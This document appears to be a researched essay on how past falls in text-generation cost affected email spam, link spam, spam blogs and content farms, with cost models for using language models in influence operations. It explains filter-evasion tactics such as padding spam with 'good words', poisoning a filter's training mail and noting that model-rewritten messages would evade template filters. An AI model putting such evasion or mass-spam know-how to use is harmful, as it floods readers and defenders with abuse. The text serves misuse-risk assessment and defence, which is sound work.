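# What earlier drops in the cost of generating text did to spam and content farms

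## How spam and content farms make money, and where the cost of text comes in

Spam is unsolicited material sent or posted in bulk, usually to make money. It appears in email, blog comments, forums and web pages that exist only for search engines to find. A content farm is a site or company that publishes very many cheap articles to collect search traffic and advertising money. Both need a great deal of text. Since about 2000 the price of text has dropped several times, and each time people feared a flood of it. Spammers got software that strung random words together, then programs that imitated the word patterns of real sentences or swapped synonyms to turn one article into hundreds. Companies found freelancers online who would write for very little. Neural networks that generate text came next, followed by ChatGPT in late 2022.

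The effects of earlier drops in the cost of text are evidence about what to expect from the latest one. Interpreting that evidence requires knowing how spam and content farms make money and how much they spend on text, because a business that spends little on text will not change much when text becomes free.

### Three ways to earn from bulk text

Spammers use bulk email to sell goods or commit fraud. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced the sale of goods from email to delivery, using nearly a billion spam links from August to October 2010 and more than 100 purchases of their own. One email, sent by the Grum botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one operator's control), showed a picture of pills with prices. Its link led to a nine-day-old Russian domain with a name server in China and a web server in Brazil. The payment page was hosted in Turkey, a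 bank in Azerbaijan received the money, and the pills arrived ten days later from Chennai, India.

The spammer usually handles only the advertising. An "affiliate programme" provides the shop, the payment processing and the goods, and pays the spammer a commission, typically 30 to 50% of each sale. According to Krebs on Security (2012), pharmacy programmes of this kind spent 30–40% of revenue on affiliates, about 7% on suppliers, 11–12% on shipping and 10% on card processing, leaving a net profit of about 20% after other costs. The cost of writing the message isn't listed separately because the affiliate pays it out of the commission, along with the much larger cost of sending.

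eWeek reported prices of $20 to $100 for a list of a million addresses and another $150 to $200 to mail them all. Botnet operators live on such fees. *The Underground Economy of Spam* estimated that the operators of one large botnet, Cutwail, made between $1.7 million and $4.2 million from June 2009 onwards, according to Dark Reading. A single template can serve a whole mailing, so the text cost of one message is close to nothing. Email fraud has much the same costs up to the click, but the fraudster then steals a password or savings instead of selling the victim pills.

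Link spammers charge clients for raising their sites' rank in search results, which brings more visitors. Search engines rank pages partly by their backlinks, the links from other pages, which the engines count as evidence that a page matters. To create backlinks, spammers post comments and forum messages containing links to a client's site, or build whole networks of sites for the purpose. eWeek put the price of this service at about $300 a month. The clients are often the same people who pay for email spam. In *PharmaLeaks*, McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues describe email, search manipulation and forum abuse as branches of one underground advertising industry, funded by sellers of counterfeit and unauthorised goods. Hardly anyone needs to read the text around a spam link. It only has to get past the search engine's checks and, in a comment section, a moderator.

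A content farm makes money by showing advertisements to people who visit its articles. It picks subjects that people type into search engines, publishes an article on each and hopes that the article ranks high in the results. An advertising network usually sells the ad space. Advertisers bid to appear beside particular subjects or search words, and the network passes part of what they pay to the farm, by the click or by the thousand views. Each visitor brings in very little, so the articles have to be cheap to produce. Because each article covers a different subject, the farm pays for new text every time it publishes.

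### Profit as a formula

The same arithmetic covers all three businesses:

profit = N × s × a × v − N × t − N × d − F

Here N is the number of items (messages, comments or articles), s is the chance that someone sees an item, a is the chance that a viewer acts by buying or clicking, and v is the value of that act to the abuser. The text of one item costs t, and d is its distribution cost, which covers what is needed to get it in front of people, such as accounts, domains, links, mail servers and search ranking. F is the fixed costs, which do not grow with the number of items. For a content farm, s is better read as the average number of viewers per item, because an article can have many readers.

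Suppose the cost of generating text falls a hundredfold. In this invented example, a content farm publishes 1,000 articles, each article draws 700 visitors, 1% of them click on an advertisement, and each click pays $1. An email spammer sends 25 million messages, one in ten reaches a reader, one reader in 25,000 buys, and each sale pays $70. Each business takes in $7,000 and makes a $1,000 profit before the cost falls.

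| | Content farm, before | Content farm, after | Email campaign, before | Email campaign, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $7,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Text | $5,000 | $50 | $60 | $0.60 |
| Distribution | $500 | $500 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Fixed costs | $500 | $500 | $940 | $940 |
| Profit | $1,000 | $5,950 | $1,000 | $1,059 |

The farm's profit rises almost sixfold and the spammer's by 6%. The cost of each additional item matters more to the public. An extra article used to cost the farm $5.50 and now costs 55 cents, so a subject needs to attract only 55 visitors to be worth covering, down from 550. This gives the farm a strong reason to publish more. The cost of another million spam messages falls only from $202.40 to $200.02, which gives the spammer no reason to change. If text makes up a tenth of an abuser's costs, even free text can cut those costs by only a tenth.

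The example holds the rest of the formula constant, but in practice the other terms change too. If many farms expand at once, they compete for the same searchers, and s falls for all of them. Better text can also raise profits without being cheaper. If more fluent wording gets the spammer's messages past filters, so that one in five reaches a reader instead of one in ten, revenue doubles to $14,000. The $59 saved on writing is trivial by comparison. For email, then, a new text generator matters mainly for its effect on s and a.

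### Uplift, marginal risk and base rates

Uplift is the extra harm an abuser can do with a new tool compared with the best tool already available. People who evaluate AI systems use the word more loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives its most common meaning as a change in human capability or performance due to AI access, and recommends that researchers specify what they are comparing with. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a ratio, the performance of people with AI divided by their performance alone.

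A language model's uplift for spam should usually be measured against the tools a spammer already has, rather than against what the spammer could write alone. Suppose a spammer can produce 5 usable articles a day by hand, 100 with a synonym-swapping program and 150 with a language model. The model multiplies output by 30 compared with writing by hand, but only by 1.5 compared with the synonym program, which this spammer already owns.

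*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) bases a framework for judging misuse on this kind of comparison. The framework assesses the marginal risk of AI models whose weights anyone can download, meaning the risk they add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. An analyst should first identify the threat and the people behind it, then describe the risk and the defences that exist without the new models, and only then look for evidence that the models add risk. The analyst should then assess how easily defenders could respond and state which assumptions the answer depends on. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published misuse studies against these six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. They stressed that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show added risk.

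Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, where attackers had long had good tools, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which the new models made much easier to produce. Marginal risk remains a "central concept" in many analyses, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). But several small steps can add up to a large change, which someone who compares each tool only with its predecessor will miss, so it makes sense to look at the tools since 2000 together as well as one at a time.

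Claims about AI misuse often need a base rate, which is how often and how strongly an outcome followed in comparable past cases. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that open models lower the cost and increase the reach of large-scale manipulation because people can run them without watermarks or other labels. Cost and reach are separate terms in the formula, and whether lower costs have usually led to greater reach is a historical question.

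The alternative is to ask experts, as Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Starting from a baseline with little or no use of AI, they estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage done, a breakdown close to the profit formula. In the one scenario that nine human experts assessed, their estimates varied far more for quantities, such as attackers and attempts, than for probabilities. Past cases can help estimate those quantities. But half a dozen cases is a small sample, and these overlap in time and involve some of the same companies, so a base rate drawn from them is a starting estimate that better evidence should override.

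### What a usable machine-written post costs

Text can be cheap to generate even when usable text is not. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, calculated the difference in cost for propagandists who fill social media with short posts. Their aims are political, but their writing costs have the same structure as a spammer's.

A human writer who earns w dollars an hour and produces L posts an hour costs w/L per post. Musser used job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations to estimate wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, which gives an average of 44 cents a post. A language model at mid-2023 prices cost between 0.06 and 2.4 cents a post, which is much cheaper if nobody needs to check the output.

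Musser thought that most campaigns would want a person to check. Say that a person can prompt the model and review its drafts α times as fast as write posts from scratch, that running the model costs IC per draft, and that a proportion p of the drafts is usable. Each draft then costs w/(αL) + IC. Because the rejected drafts cost money too, a usable post costs that sum divided by p, and the model saves money whenever

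(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

In the middle of Musser's ranges, a writer earns $5.47 an hour and produces 15 posts an hour, so a human post costs 36 cents. A language model's draft costs about 1 cent to generate and 6 cents to review, assuming that reviewing is six times as fast as writing. If three in four drafts are usable, each usable post costs a little over 9 cents. If only one in ten is usable, each costs 71 cents, and the operator would do better to keep the writers. Over the full range of his assumptions, Musser found that the model breaks even, on average, when about 25% of its drafts are usable (95% interval 12% to 51%). When 75% are usable, the expected saving is over 67% per post, or about $3 million on a campaign of ten million posts, with an interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

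In the worked example, the model costs about a thirty-sixth as much as a human writer, but a usable post is only about four times cheaper. Making the model another hundred times cheaper would take only about a cent off each 7-cent draft, because the rest pays for the reviewer. The large saving comes only when the operator can do without a reviewer. Musser acknowledged that this may already work for campaigns that only aim to distract, where the quality of a single post hardly matters. Link spam is similar, since it is written mainly for search engines.

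As Musser said, the model leaves out distribution, and maintaining a large set of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts. Kapoor and colleagues also argued that distribution is likely to overshadow content creation in disinformation. The model also leaves out gains in quality, such as avoiding the copied phrases and stilted English that have exposed operations. And operators may not adopt a technology even if it should save them money. Musser noted that analysts had predicted a wave of Russian "deepfakes", or AI-faked images and video, in the 2010s, but these remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed.

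### Questions for each case, and two kinds of defence

Comparing drops in the cost of text requires the same facts about each: what a usable item cost before and after, whether abusers adopted the new method, whether the volume of abuse grew, and how much of it reached anyone. One of these can change without another. For example, volume can rise tenfold with no rise in reach if a filter catches nearly everything. Harm must be considered separately because it bears little relation to what abusers earn. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and their merchants took in around $200 million worldwide.

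Text-based defences against spam and content farms, such as word filters and AI-text detectors, judge the words themselves. Source-based defences judge where text comes from or how it earns money, by checking the sender, account, domain, links or payments. Cheap, fluent, endlessly varied text is a direct problem for text-based defences, but it doesn't help a spammer get a trusted mail server or a bank account.

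AI companies could also try to make text expensive again by watching for abusers and cutting them off. Musser estimates that if a slightly worse open model is available (70% usable drafts against 75%), monitoring can add at most about $740,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign, well short of the $3 million the operator saves.

Source-based defences are much stronger when the abuser can't easily replace what the defender takes away. Levchenko and colleagues compared how hard it was for email spammers to replace different resources. A new domain could cost less than a dollar, and hosting that ignores complaints started at $30 a month. A new merchant account, which a shop needs to accept cards, took at least five days and often much longer, and few banks knowingly accepted such customers. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. The researchers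 kept placing orders for another four months, during which many of the programmes switched banks, but only one bank was new to the study.

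## Random words in email spam, 2002 to 2010

Early email filters relied on hand-written rules, such as blocking any message containing the word "click". That rule alone would have caught 79.7% of the spam that the programmer Paul Graham had collected, along with 1.2% of his legitimate mail. Catching the last few percent of spam was much harder, and stricter rules blocked more real messages. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) proposed that software should learn from past mail which words indicated spam. Graham later told USENIX, a computing association, that he hadn't invented this "Bayesian" filtering, only a version that worked well and was easy to build. As such filters spread, spammers began padding their messages with random words to get past them.

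### How a Bayesian filter scores a message

Graham's filter starts from two collections of old mail, one of spam and one of legitimate messages, with about 4,000 messages in each. For every word it computes a spam probability:

p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G)

Here b and g are the number of times the word occurs in the spam and in the legitimate mail, and B and G are the number of messages in each collection. The 2 makes the filter more likely to let mail through, because losing a real message is worse than receiving a spam. Suppose a word occurs 200 times in 4,000 spams and 10 times in 4,000 legitimate messages. Then b/B is 0.05, 2g/G is 0.005, and p is 0.05/0.055, or about 0.91. The filter keeps p between 0.01 and 0.99, and gives 0.4 to a word it has no record of.

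When a new message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them as if each were independent evidence:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₅))

Graham's filter classifies a message as spam if it scores above 0.9. In his mail, the word "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" had one of 0.99. A message containing both words and no other evidence would score 0.9603/(0.9603 + 0.0003), or 99.97%.

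The same arithmetic shows what a spammer gains by adding words. A score of 99.97% means odds of about 3,200 to 1 that the message is spam. Each added word with a spam probability of 0.01 divides those odds by 99, so one such word leaves the score at 97%, but two bring it down to 25% and the message gets through. An invented string like "xqzvbn" has the default probability of 0.4, which cuts the odds by only a third. Thirteen such strings would fill the remaining places among the fifteen words and still leave the score at 94%.

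So the spammer needs words strongly associated with legitimate mail, and these differ from person to person. For Graham, who writes about programming languages, "Lisp" worked almost like a password. Real spam also gives the filter many more than two words to judge. In one message that Graham analysed, more than fifteen words had a spam probability of 0.99, many of them from the technical headers that record how a message was sent. A filter built from his own mail missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate messages.

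### Why spammers added text

Some mail providers also shared databases of "hashes", short codes computed from the text of known spam, and blocked any message with a matching code. Invented strings, which are useless against Graham's filter, work well against these databases because they make every copy of a message different. *Botnet Judo* (Pitsillidis, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) reports that spammers developed languages for writing message templates around 2005 to get around the databases. Graham had predicted that spammers would turn to fill-in-the-blank messages if hashes became a serious obstacle.

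Spammers added ordinary words and passages of prose to get past Bayesian filters. A bare list of unrelated words is fairly easy to detect, but Lowd and Meek pointed out in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) that a spammer could hide the list by copying paragraphs from the web that happened to contain the right words. Spammers could also generate sentences, for instance as Markov text, in which a program picks each word at random from those that followed the previous few words in a sample.

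Added words can also do damage after the filter has caught the message, because a filter that learns from spam full of everyday words may start to treat those words as signs of spam in real mail. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes a 2004 experiment at Dalhousie University in which common English words in the spam reduced a filter's precision (the share of blocked messages that really are spam) from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

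### Did the added words work?

Graham-Cumming noted that companies selling other kinds of filter tended to say random words defeated Bayesian filters, while companies selling Bayesian filters said they didn't. In his 2004 test, only 0.04% of short spams with random words added got through.

The same year, Wittel and Wu got a very different result with one of the two filters they tested in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*. They took a short advertisement for spyware removal that both filters recognised as spam and added between 10 and 400 words, making 1,000 versions at each length. CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes, which sorts mail into spam, legitimate and unsure, classed 978 of the 1,000 versions with 100 random dictionary words as unsure and none as legitimate. When the added words were common English ones, it classed 943 versions as legitimate with 100 words and all 1,000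 with 200.

Wittel and Wu then added the original advertisement to SpamBayes's training mail. This helped only a little. The filter still let through 735 of the versions with 100 common words and all of those with 200. But they didn't train the filter on any of the padded versions, which is what a user would do by marking one as spam.

Graham-Cumming reported another objection, that the test messages had very few headers, so the filter lacked evidence it would normally have. In *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, Meyer (2004), a SpamBayes developer, also questioned how Wittel and Wu had trained the filter. When he repeated the experiment, SpamBayes passed 781 versions with 100 common words added and 319 with 50, whereas Wittel and Wu had seen none pass with 50. His filter was less than certain about the advertisement even without added words, scoring it at 0.93. The weakness was real,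 but an experiment on one short message can't show how much added words would have helped ordinary spam.

Lowd and Meek used much more mail, building two filters from 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled and testing them on 10,000 messages from the first week of May 2004. One was a "naive Bayes" filter, closely related to Graham's. The other was a "maximum entropy" filter, which also gives each word a weight but chooses the weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. For each method of choosing words, they calculated how many a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

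Adding random dictionary words to a spam message made filters more likely to block it, because so many spams already contained them that an odd word had become a sign of spam. Other methods worked, and they worked far better if the spammer could send test messages and see which the filter blocked.

| How the spammer chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages |
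|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | no number helps | no number helps | none |
| Common English words | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 | none |
| Words common in ordinary text but rare in spam (best list) | 112 | 149 | none |
| First good words found by testing | 59 | 20 | about 3,000 to 4,300 |
| Best words found by testing | 29 | 9 | about 62,000 to 69,000 |

These filters were easier to fool than Graham's in one respect. Every user shared the same filter, so a word list that worked for one mailbox worked for all. They also blocked 10% of legitimate mail, although Lowd and Meek attributed some of that to users' labelling mistakes.

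Retraining the filters undid nearly all of the attack's effect. Lowd and Meek padded spam with words from the lists found by testing, stopping when a message got through or reached 100 extra words. Before retraining, this cut the amount of spam blocked by the naive Bayes filter by 63% or 87%, depending on the list, and the amount blocked by the maximum entropy filter by more than 99%. They then retrained each filter with 5,000 recent messages in which the spam had been padded the same way, and repeated the attack on other messages. Both filters blocked about as much spam as before any attack, with differences of less than 1.5%.

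This test favoured the defender because the spammer couldn't search for new words after the retraining. Lowd and Meek said that in practice the outcome would depend on who adapted faster. Retraining also gives the attacker a new target, the training mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) showed that someone who controls 1% of the training messages can make SpamBayes useless, and they proposed defences. Graham-Cumming's cruder attack, which flooded a filter with one-word spams, took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 real ones delivered.

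Spammers could always get words for free from a dictionary. It was more useful to know how a particular filter would react, and an email provider can withhold much of that information by not returning delivery errors and by blocking remote images, which tell the sender that someone has opened a message.

### How the Storm botnet wrote its messages

For *Spamcraft* (2009), Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a botnet that became one of the largest sources of spam in 2007. They collected its instructions over ten months and identified 94 types of campaign, aimed at more than 630 million addresses.

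Each infected computer in the Storm botnet requested and received a package containing a message template, word lists (called "dictionaries") and about 1,000 addresses. The template had blanks for random characters and for dictionary entries, such as subject lines, senders' names and links. The computer filled in the blanks anew for each address, sent the message and reported which deliveries had failed. The dictionaries also held fragments of ordinary prose, including "A part of The New York Times Company." The template with the most blanks, for a stock scam, used dictionary entries 50 times, mostly as meaningless filler.

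Very little of this variety required anyone to write new text. The pharmacy campaign ran on 241 days and used almost 70,000 different templates, but only ten message bodies. Nearly all the rest of the variation came from a number in the headers that increased with each new template. Kreibich and colleagues concluded that spammers operated on a frightening scale without needing truly sophisticated methods.

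Spammers could vary the text around a link freely, but the link had to lead to a working shop, so the links took more effort to maintain than the wording. The pharmacy campaign went through 557 domains and used each for 5.6 days on average. Domains appeared on a public blacklist an average of 18 minutes after the campaign first used them, and half were listed before the researchers had seen them in use.

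### Recovering the template from the spam

Templates make every message different but give them all a common structure. Pitsillidis and colleagues used this structure to build a filter called Judo. They ran captured spam programs on isolated computers and collected the output. Their software looks for stretches of at least six characters that occur in every message, which must be the template's fixed text. If the same phrases recur in a gap between these stretches, they probably come from a dictionary. Otherwise, the software treats the gap as random characters. The resulting pattern, which an ordinary mail filter can use, specifies the fixed text and whether each gap holds one of the recurring phrases or any string.

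Given 1,000 messages from a Storm template, Judo missed none of the later pharmacy spam or of the spam that spread Storm itself. Stock scams were harder to filter because the messages were short, had no links and consisted entirely of phrases from large dictionaries. For 99% of the stock scam templates, Judo still missed at most 0.22% of the spam when given 1,000 examples, but with 100 examples it could produce a safe pattern for only 55% of the templates.

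In a more realistic test on four other botnets, the researchers learned the patterns from one infected computer and tried them on spam from other computers in the same botnet. With 100 messages to learn each new template, Judo missed between 0.13% and 1.13% of the spam. None of its patterns matched any of the more than one million legitimate messages tested.

Other filters did well on some of this spam and badly on the rest. The researchers trained a widely used Bayesian filter on about 1,000 recent spams of all kinds, then tested it on 5,180 messages from a botnet called Waledac. It scored 96% of them at zero, meaning certainly not spam, because they lacked the words it had learned to associate with spam. A commercial filter caught all the Waledac spam by its links, but only 7.5% of the spam from another botnet, Gheg, which sent advertisements in German with links that passed through Google.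 Filters that judge the source were also vulnerable to spam from senders with a good reputation, which made up about 16% of the spam at one large mail server. Nearly half of that came from a single webmail company. Judo, which judges only the text, could catch spam that the checks on links and senders had missed.

Judo was a prototype, and its speed was a concern. Boing Boing's *Fighting spam with captured botnet hosts* (2010) quoted the chairman of an industry group against email abuse, who warned that botnets were big enough to send a very substantial campaign during a one-minute delay. Spammers could also have responded by giving each infected computer its own template or by shuffling the order of words. Pitsillidis and colleagues thought shuffling had limits, because a sales pitch has to stay readable. Their method needs recurring phrases, and a language model that rewrote each message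 from scratch would leave far fewer of them.

### What the text cost beside everything else

*Dirty Jobs* (Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues, 2011) studied seven years of job postings on the hiring site Freelancer.com. Buyers who named a price for sending bulk email offered a median of $1.00 per 1,000 messages and a mean of $5.62, which a few high offers pulled up. When the researchers posted their own job, for a mailing to three million people, they received five bids with prices, ranging from $0.30 to $2 per 1,000 with a median of $0.75. These are opening offers, so final prices may have differed. Most buyers supplied their own address lists, so they were paying mainly for delivery.

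The text cost almost nothing compared with sending it. Pitsillidis and colleagues mention a Storm campaign that produced almost 350 million messages from nine templates. At a generous $100 per template, the text would have cost $900, or about a quarter of a cent per 1,000 messages, compared with a dollar to send them. Better software for writing templates could have saved the spammer at most that quarter of a cent.

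Response rates mattered far more. For *Spamalytics* (2008), researchers who had infiltrated the Storm botnet changed the links in some of its pharmacy spam to lead to a harmless copy of the shop. Storm sent almost 350 million of these messages over 26 days. Mail servers accepted about a quarter of them, some 10,500 people visited the site, and 28 tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million messages sent. Even so, the researchers estimated that a network the size of Storm would bring in about $7,000 a day.

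At a dollar per 1,000 messages, finding one such customer would cost $12,400. Even at the $150 to $200 per million that eWeek reported, it would cost around $2,000, far more than an order of pills is worth. Storm's pharmacy spam could only have been profitable for someone who sent it for much less, most likely the botnet's own operators. The buyers on Freelancer.com must have expected a much better response, perhaps because they were writing to their own customers.

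Purchases by Levchenko and colleagues in 2010 suggested that the spammers' weak point was the bank account. Graham had thought it was the message, since spammers had found a way around every other barrier. The 76 payments the researchers could trace went through just 13 banks, and most of the pharmacy programmes relied on two, in Azerbaijan and Latvia. A replacement bank was much harder to find than a new domain or server, and it had to belong to the Visa or Mastercard network because hardly any Western customers could pay otherwise.

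### Spam's share of email

More than 90% of all email was spam by 2009, according to several reports that Kreibich and colleagues cite. Graham had expected good filters to make spam so unprofitable that people would stop sending it. Kreibich and colleagues argue that filters were partly responsible for the growth, because spammers had to send more to make the same money. If a new filter stops nine out of ten messages that used to get through, a spammer has to send ten times as many to reach the same number of readers, which is cheap with a botnet.

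Spam can make up a high share of email traffic even when little of it reaches anyone. The *Spamalytics* study added test accounts to Storm's address lists. Fewer than one in 10,000 pharmacy messages reached the inbox at Gmail or Yahoo, and none did at Hotmail.

The 2009 figure is a single data point. Testing what drives spam would require the share for each year up to 2021, compared with the dates of botnet shutdowns, new blocklists and changes at the banks. The history of individual botnets gives weaker evidence. Storm went silent on 21 September 2008, when its servers went offline, yet spam still made up over 90% of email the next year. Storm had already shrunk by then, and other botnets were available. Researchers, internet providers and police acted against Cutwail in late 2010, but *Master of Puppets* (2015) counts it among the world's largest spam botnets from 2007 to 2012. Taking down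 one network didn't end the business, but these cases don't show how far total spam volume dipped afterwards.

Blocklists worked very well against the badly secured mail servers that spammers had once used, according to Pitsillidis and colleagues, and so pushed spammers towards botnets from about 2004. Botnets were much harder to block. *The Underground Economy of Spam* explains that the computers in a botnet change all the time, so a list of their addresses soon goes out of date. On payments, Levchenko and colleagues observed changes of bank, but these don't show whether anyone sent less spam.

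Changes in text probably do not explain the rises and falls in spam during these years. Pitsillidis and colleagues observed that the template languages spammers adopted around 2005 had barely changed by 2010. In that time Storm appeared, grew into one of the largest spam networks in the world and disappeared, while its methods of varying text stayed much the same.

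## Markov-chain pages and spam blogs, 2003 to 2012

Spam web pages, like the text around spam links, are meant mainly for search engines, and they have to look like original documents about something people search for. A program that imitates the word patterns of real sentences can produce any number of such pages, and during these years spammers could publish them on free blog hosts.

### How a Markov generator works

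A Markov generator needs a sample of real text and a table of which words follow which. Suppose the sample is three sentences long: "A loan from the bank can pay for a car. The car from the dealer can wait. The bank can refuse a loan." Going through it pair by pair gives this table:

| Word | Words that follow it in the sample |
|---|---|
| (start of sentence) | the (twice), a |
| a | loan (twice), car |
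| the | bank (twice), car, dealer |
| loan | from, full stop |
| car | from, full stop |
| from | the (twice) |
| bank | can (twice) |
| dealer | can |
| can | pay, wait, refuse |
| pay | for |
| for | a |
| refuse | a |
| wait | full stop |

The program starts a sentence with "the" two-thirds of the time, because two of the three sample sentences do. It then picks one of the words listed for "the", then one of the words listed for that word, and so on until it picks a full stop. One possible result is "The dealer can refuse a car from the bank can wait."

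Every pair of neighbouring words in that line comes from the sample, so it sounds natural for a few words at a time. It drifts because the program chooses each word based only on the one before it. By the time it chooses what follows "the bank can", the dealer and the refusal no longer affect the choice. The line is also new. Even with this tiny sample, the program would write it only once in 648 attempts, and with a sample of thousands of pages it would almost never produce the same page twice.

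A program that looks at the last two words does better. After "bank can", its table lists "pay" and "refuse" but not "wait". It might write "The car from the bank can refuse a loan", which is grammatical but absurd. Looking at more words makes the text more fluent, but most long runs of words occur only once in any sample, so the program increasingly copies its sample.

*Detecting Fake Content with Relative Entropy Scoring* (Lavergne, Urvoy and Yvon, 2008) quotes a page that spammers had hidden on a University of Rennes website. One sentence begins "The necklace tree is being buttonholed to play cellos", and the names of potency drugs appear every few lines. The researchers thought a generator using word pairs had probably written the page. Spammers often took the sample text for such generators from the search results for the words they wanted to rank for, which kept the nonsense roughly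 on topic.

### Word lists and stitched pages

Spammers had other ways to fill a page. The crudest was a list of popular search words, which is easy to detect because it lacks the normal proportion of words like "the" and "of". Template programs could produce better text. One called the Dada Engine generates essays on postmodernism that might fool a tired reader, but someone has to write its many rules by hand, and its output has recognizable patterns. Lavergne and colleagues noted that it never produced a sentence of fewer than five words or used more than 2,500 different words.

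Most fake pages were patchworks of sentences or phrases copied from other sites. Each piece reads well on its own, but search engines can recognise long copied passages by near-duplicate detection. Short copied phrases can also reveal spam. Lavergne and colleagues searched Google for "16 species worldwide", a phrase typical of Wikipedia, and found six pages, two of which were spam, including a casino page hidden on a massage forum.

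Copying text already cost almost nothing, so Markov generators hardly reduced the cost of filling a page. Their advantage over copying was that they made pages that matched no others. At least one free tool, RSSGM, offered both methods. Even so, Lavergne and colleagues remarked in 2008 that spammers were only starting to use generators of this kind. Markov text therefore can't account for most of the web spam before then.

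### Free blogs and the flood of October 2005

A spam blog, or "splog", exists to show advertisements or to link to sites that its owner wants to promote. Kolari, Finin and Joshi (2006), in *SVMs for the Blogosphere*, explained why blogs suited spammers. Hosting services, many of them free, let software post automatically. Blog search engines listed the newest posts first, so a spammer could reach the top of the results by posting often, without building up backlinks. Blogs therefore saved spammers money mainly on distribution.

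Over the weekend of 15 and 16 October 2005, spammers flooded Blogspot, the free host for Google's Blogger service, with spam blogs. A script had created them, according to MediaPost's *how to fight those surging splogs* (2005). Blogger deleted 13,155, according to Miller's *Ground under the boot* (2005). In *Splog Explosion* (2005), the software developer Tim Bray wrote that when he opened his feed of new blog posts at eight o'clock, 30 of the 31 entries were from spam blogs, and another 15 entries arrived by a quarter to ten. He thought a reader might take the spam for real at first glance.

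Blogger already made people solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated sign-ups, before they could create a blog. But Blogger's *On Spam* (2005) reported that spammers had people solving the puzzles by hand, and that the company could see in its logs when these workers came online. Blogger decided against requiring a puzzle before every post because that would have burdened legitimate users without stopping human solvers. It planned extra checks for suspected spammers and published the list of deleted blogs so that search services could remove them too.

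Seltzer (2005), in *No Mercy To Sploggers*, blamed spam blogs on a sign-up process that was easy and probably scriptable. He also reported that the blog search engine IceRocket had stopped indexing Blogspot entirely, including its legitimate blogs.

### What share of blogs was spam

A University of Maryland group measured spam blogs at several points between publication and search results. For *Characterizing the Splogosphere*, Kolari, Java and Finin analysed 15 million "pings", the automatic notices that blogs send to a central server when they have a new post, which search engines use to find fresh material. The group also sampled the index of Technorati, a large blog search engine, for *SVMs for the Blogosphere* and *Detecting Spam Blogs* (Kolari, Java and colleagues, 2006).

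| What the researchers counted | Period | Share that was spam |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses sending pings, English | Nov–Dec 2005 | about 88% |
| Pings, English | Nov–Dec 2005 | about 75% |
| Pings, English | January 2007 | 64% |
| 2,600 blogs from Technorati, largest hosts excluded | May–Aug 2005 | 25% |
| 10,000 blogs that had passed Technorati's spam filters | about 2006 | 15% |

Ping counts overstate the problem because pings were free to send. Many came from pages that weren't blogs, or from blogs that no longer existed. The shares of spam in Technorati's index are closer to what a searcher might have seen.

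The researchers labelled the 2,600 blogs by hand, but the other figures depend on software that was right about 90% of the time. If it misjudged one in ten spam blogs and one in ten genuine ones, a measured spam share of 15% would mean a true share of about 6%, and a measured 75% would mean about 81%.

The lower share in 2007 doesn't necessarily mean there was less spam. In *Pings, Spings, Splogs and the Splogosphere*, Kolari (2007) concluded that the growth of spam pings had levelled off. But he also found that MySpace, which had relatively little spam, had become the largest source of blogs. Without MySpace, about 84% of pings in all languages were spam, compared with 53% with it.

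### How the blog classifier worked

The group's classifier was a support vector machine, which gave each word a positive or negative weight, added up the weights of the words on a blog's home page and compared the total with a threshold. The group trained it on 700 spam blogs and 700 real ones to find the weights that left the widest gap between the two groups.

The most useful words were ones that a human reader would overlook. Real bloggers wrote "I", "we" and "my", and their pages had phrases like "2 comments". Spam blogs more often contained "comments off", "uncategorized" and "New York", which was an expensive advertising term. Using only whether each word was present, the classifier scored as high as 0.95, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. (The score is the chance that it rates a random spam blog as more suspicious than a random real one.)

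Kolari and colleagues also tried thirteen measures designed for the purpose, such as how much a page could be compressed and how many hyphens its links contained. Together these reached only 0.75. Adding information about which blogs linked to which was no more accurate than using the words alone.

The text-based defence worked well, but it relied on spam blogs not sounding like personal diaries. It may also have been recognising the output of particular software. Finin, Java and Joshi reported in *Towards Spam Detection at Ping Servers* (2007) that the telltale features of spam blogs were tied to the tools that made them.

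### Detecting spam on the wider web

For *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (2006), Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues reviewed by hand a random sample of 17,168 English pages from the 105 million pages that Microsoft's search engine had collected in August 2004. They judged 2,364 of them, or 13.8%, to be spam, even though the search engine had already discarded some spam. The figure covers every kind of spam page, and the study doesn't count machine-written text separately.

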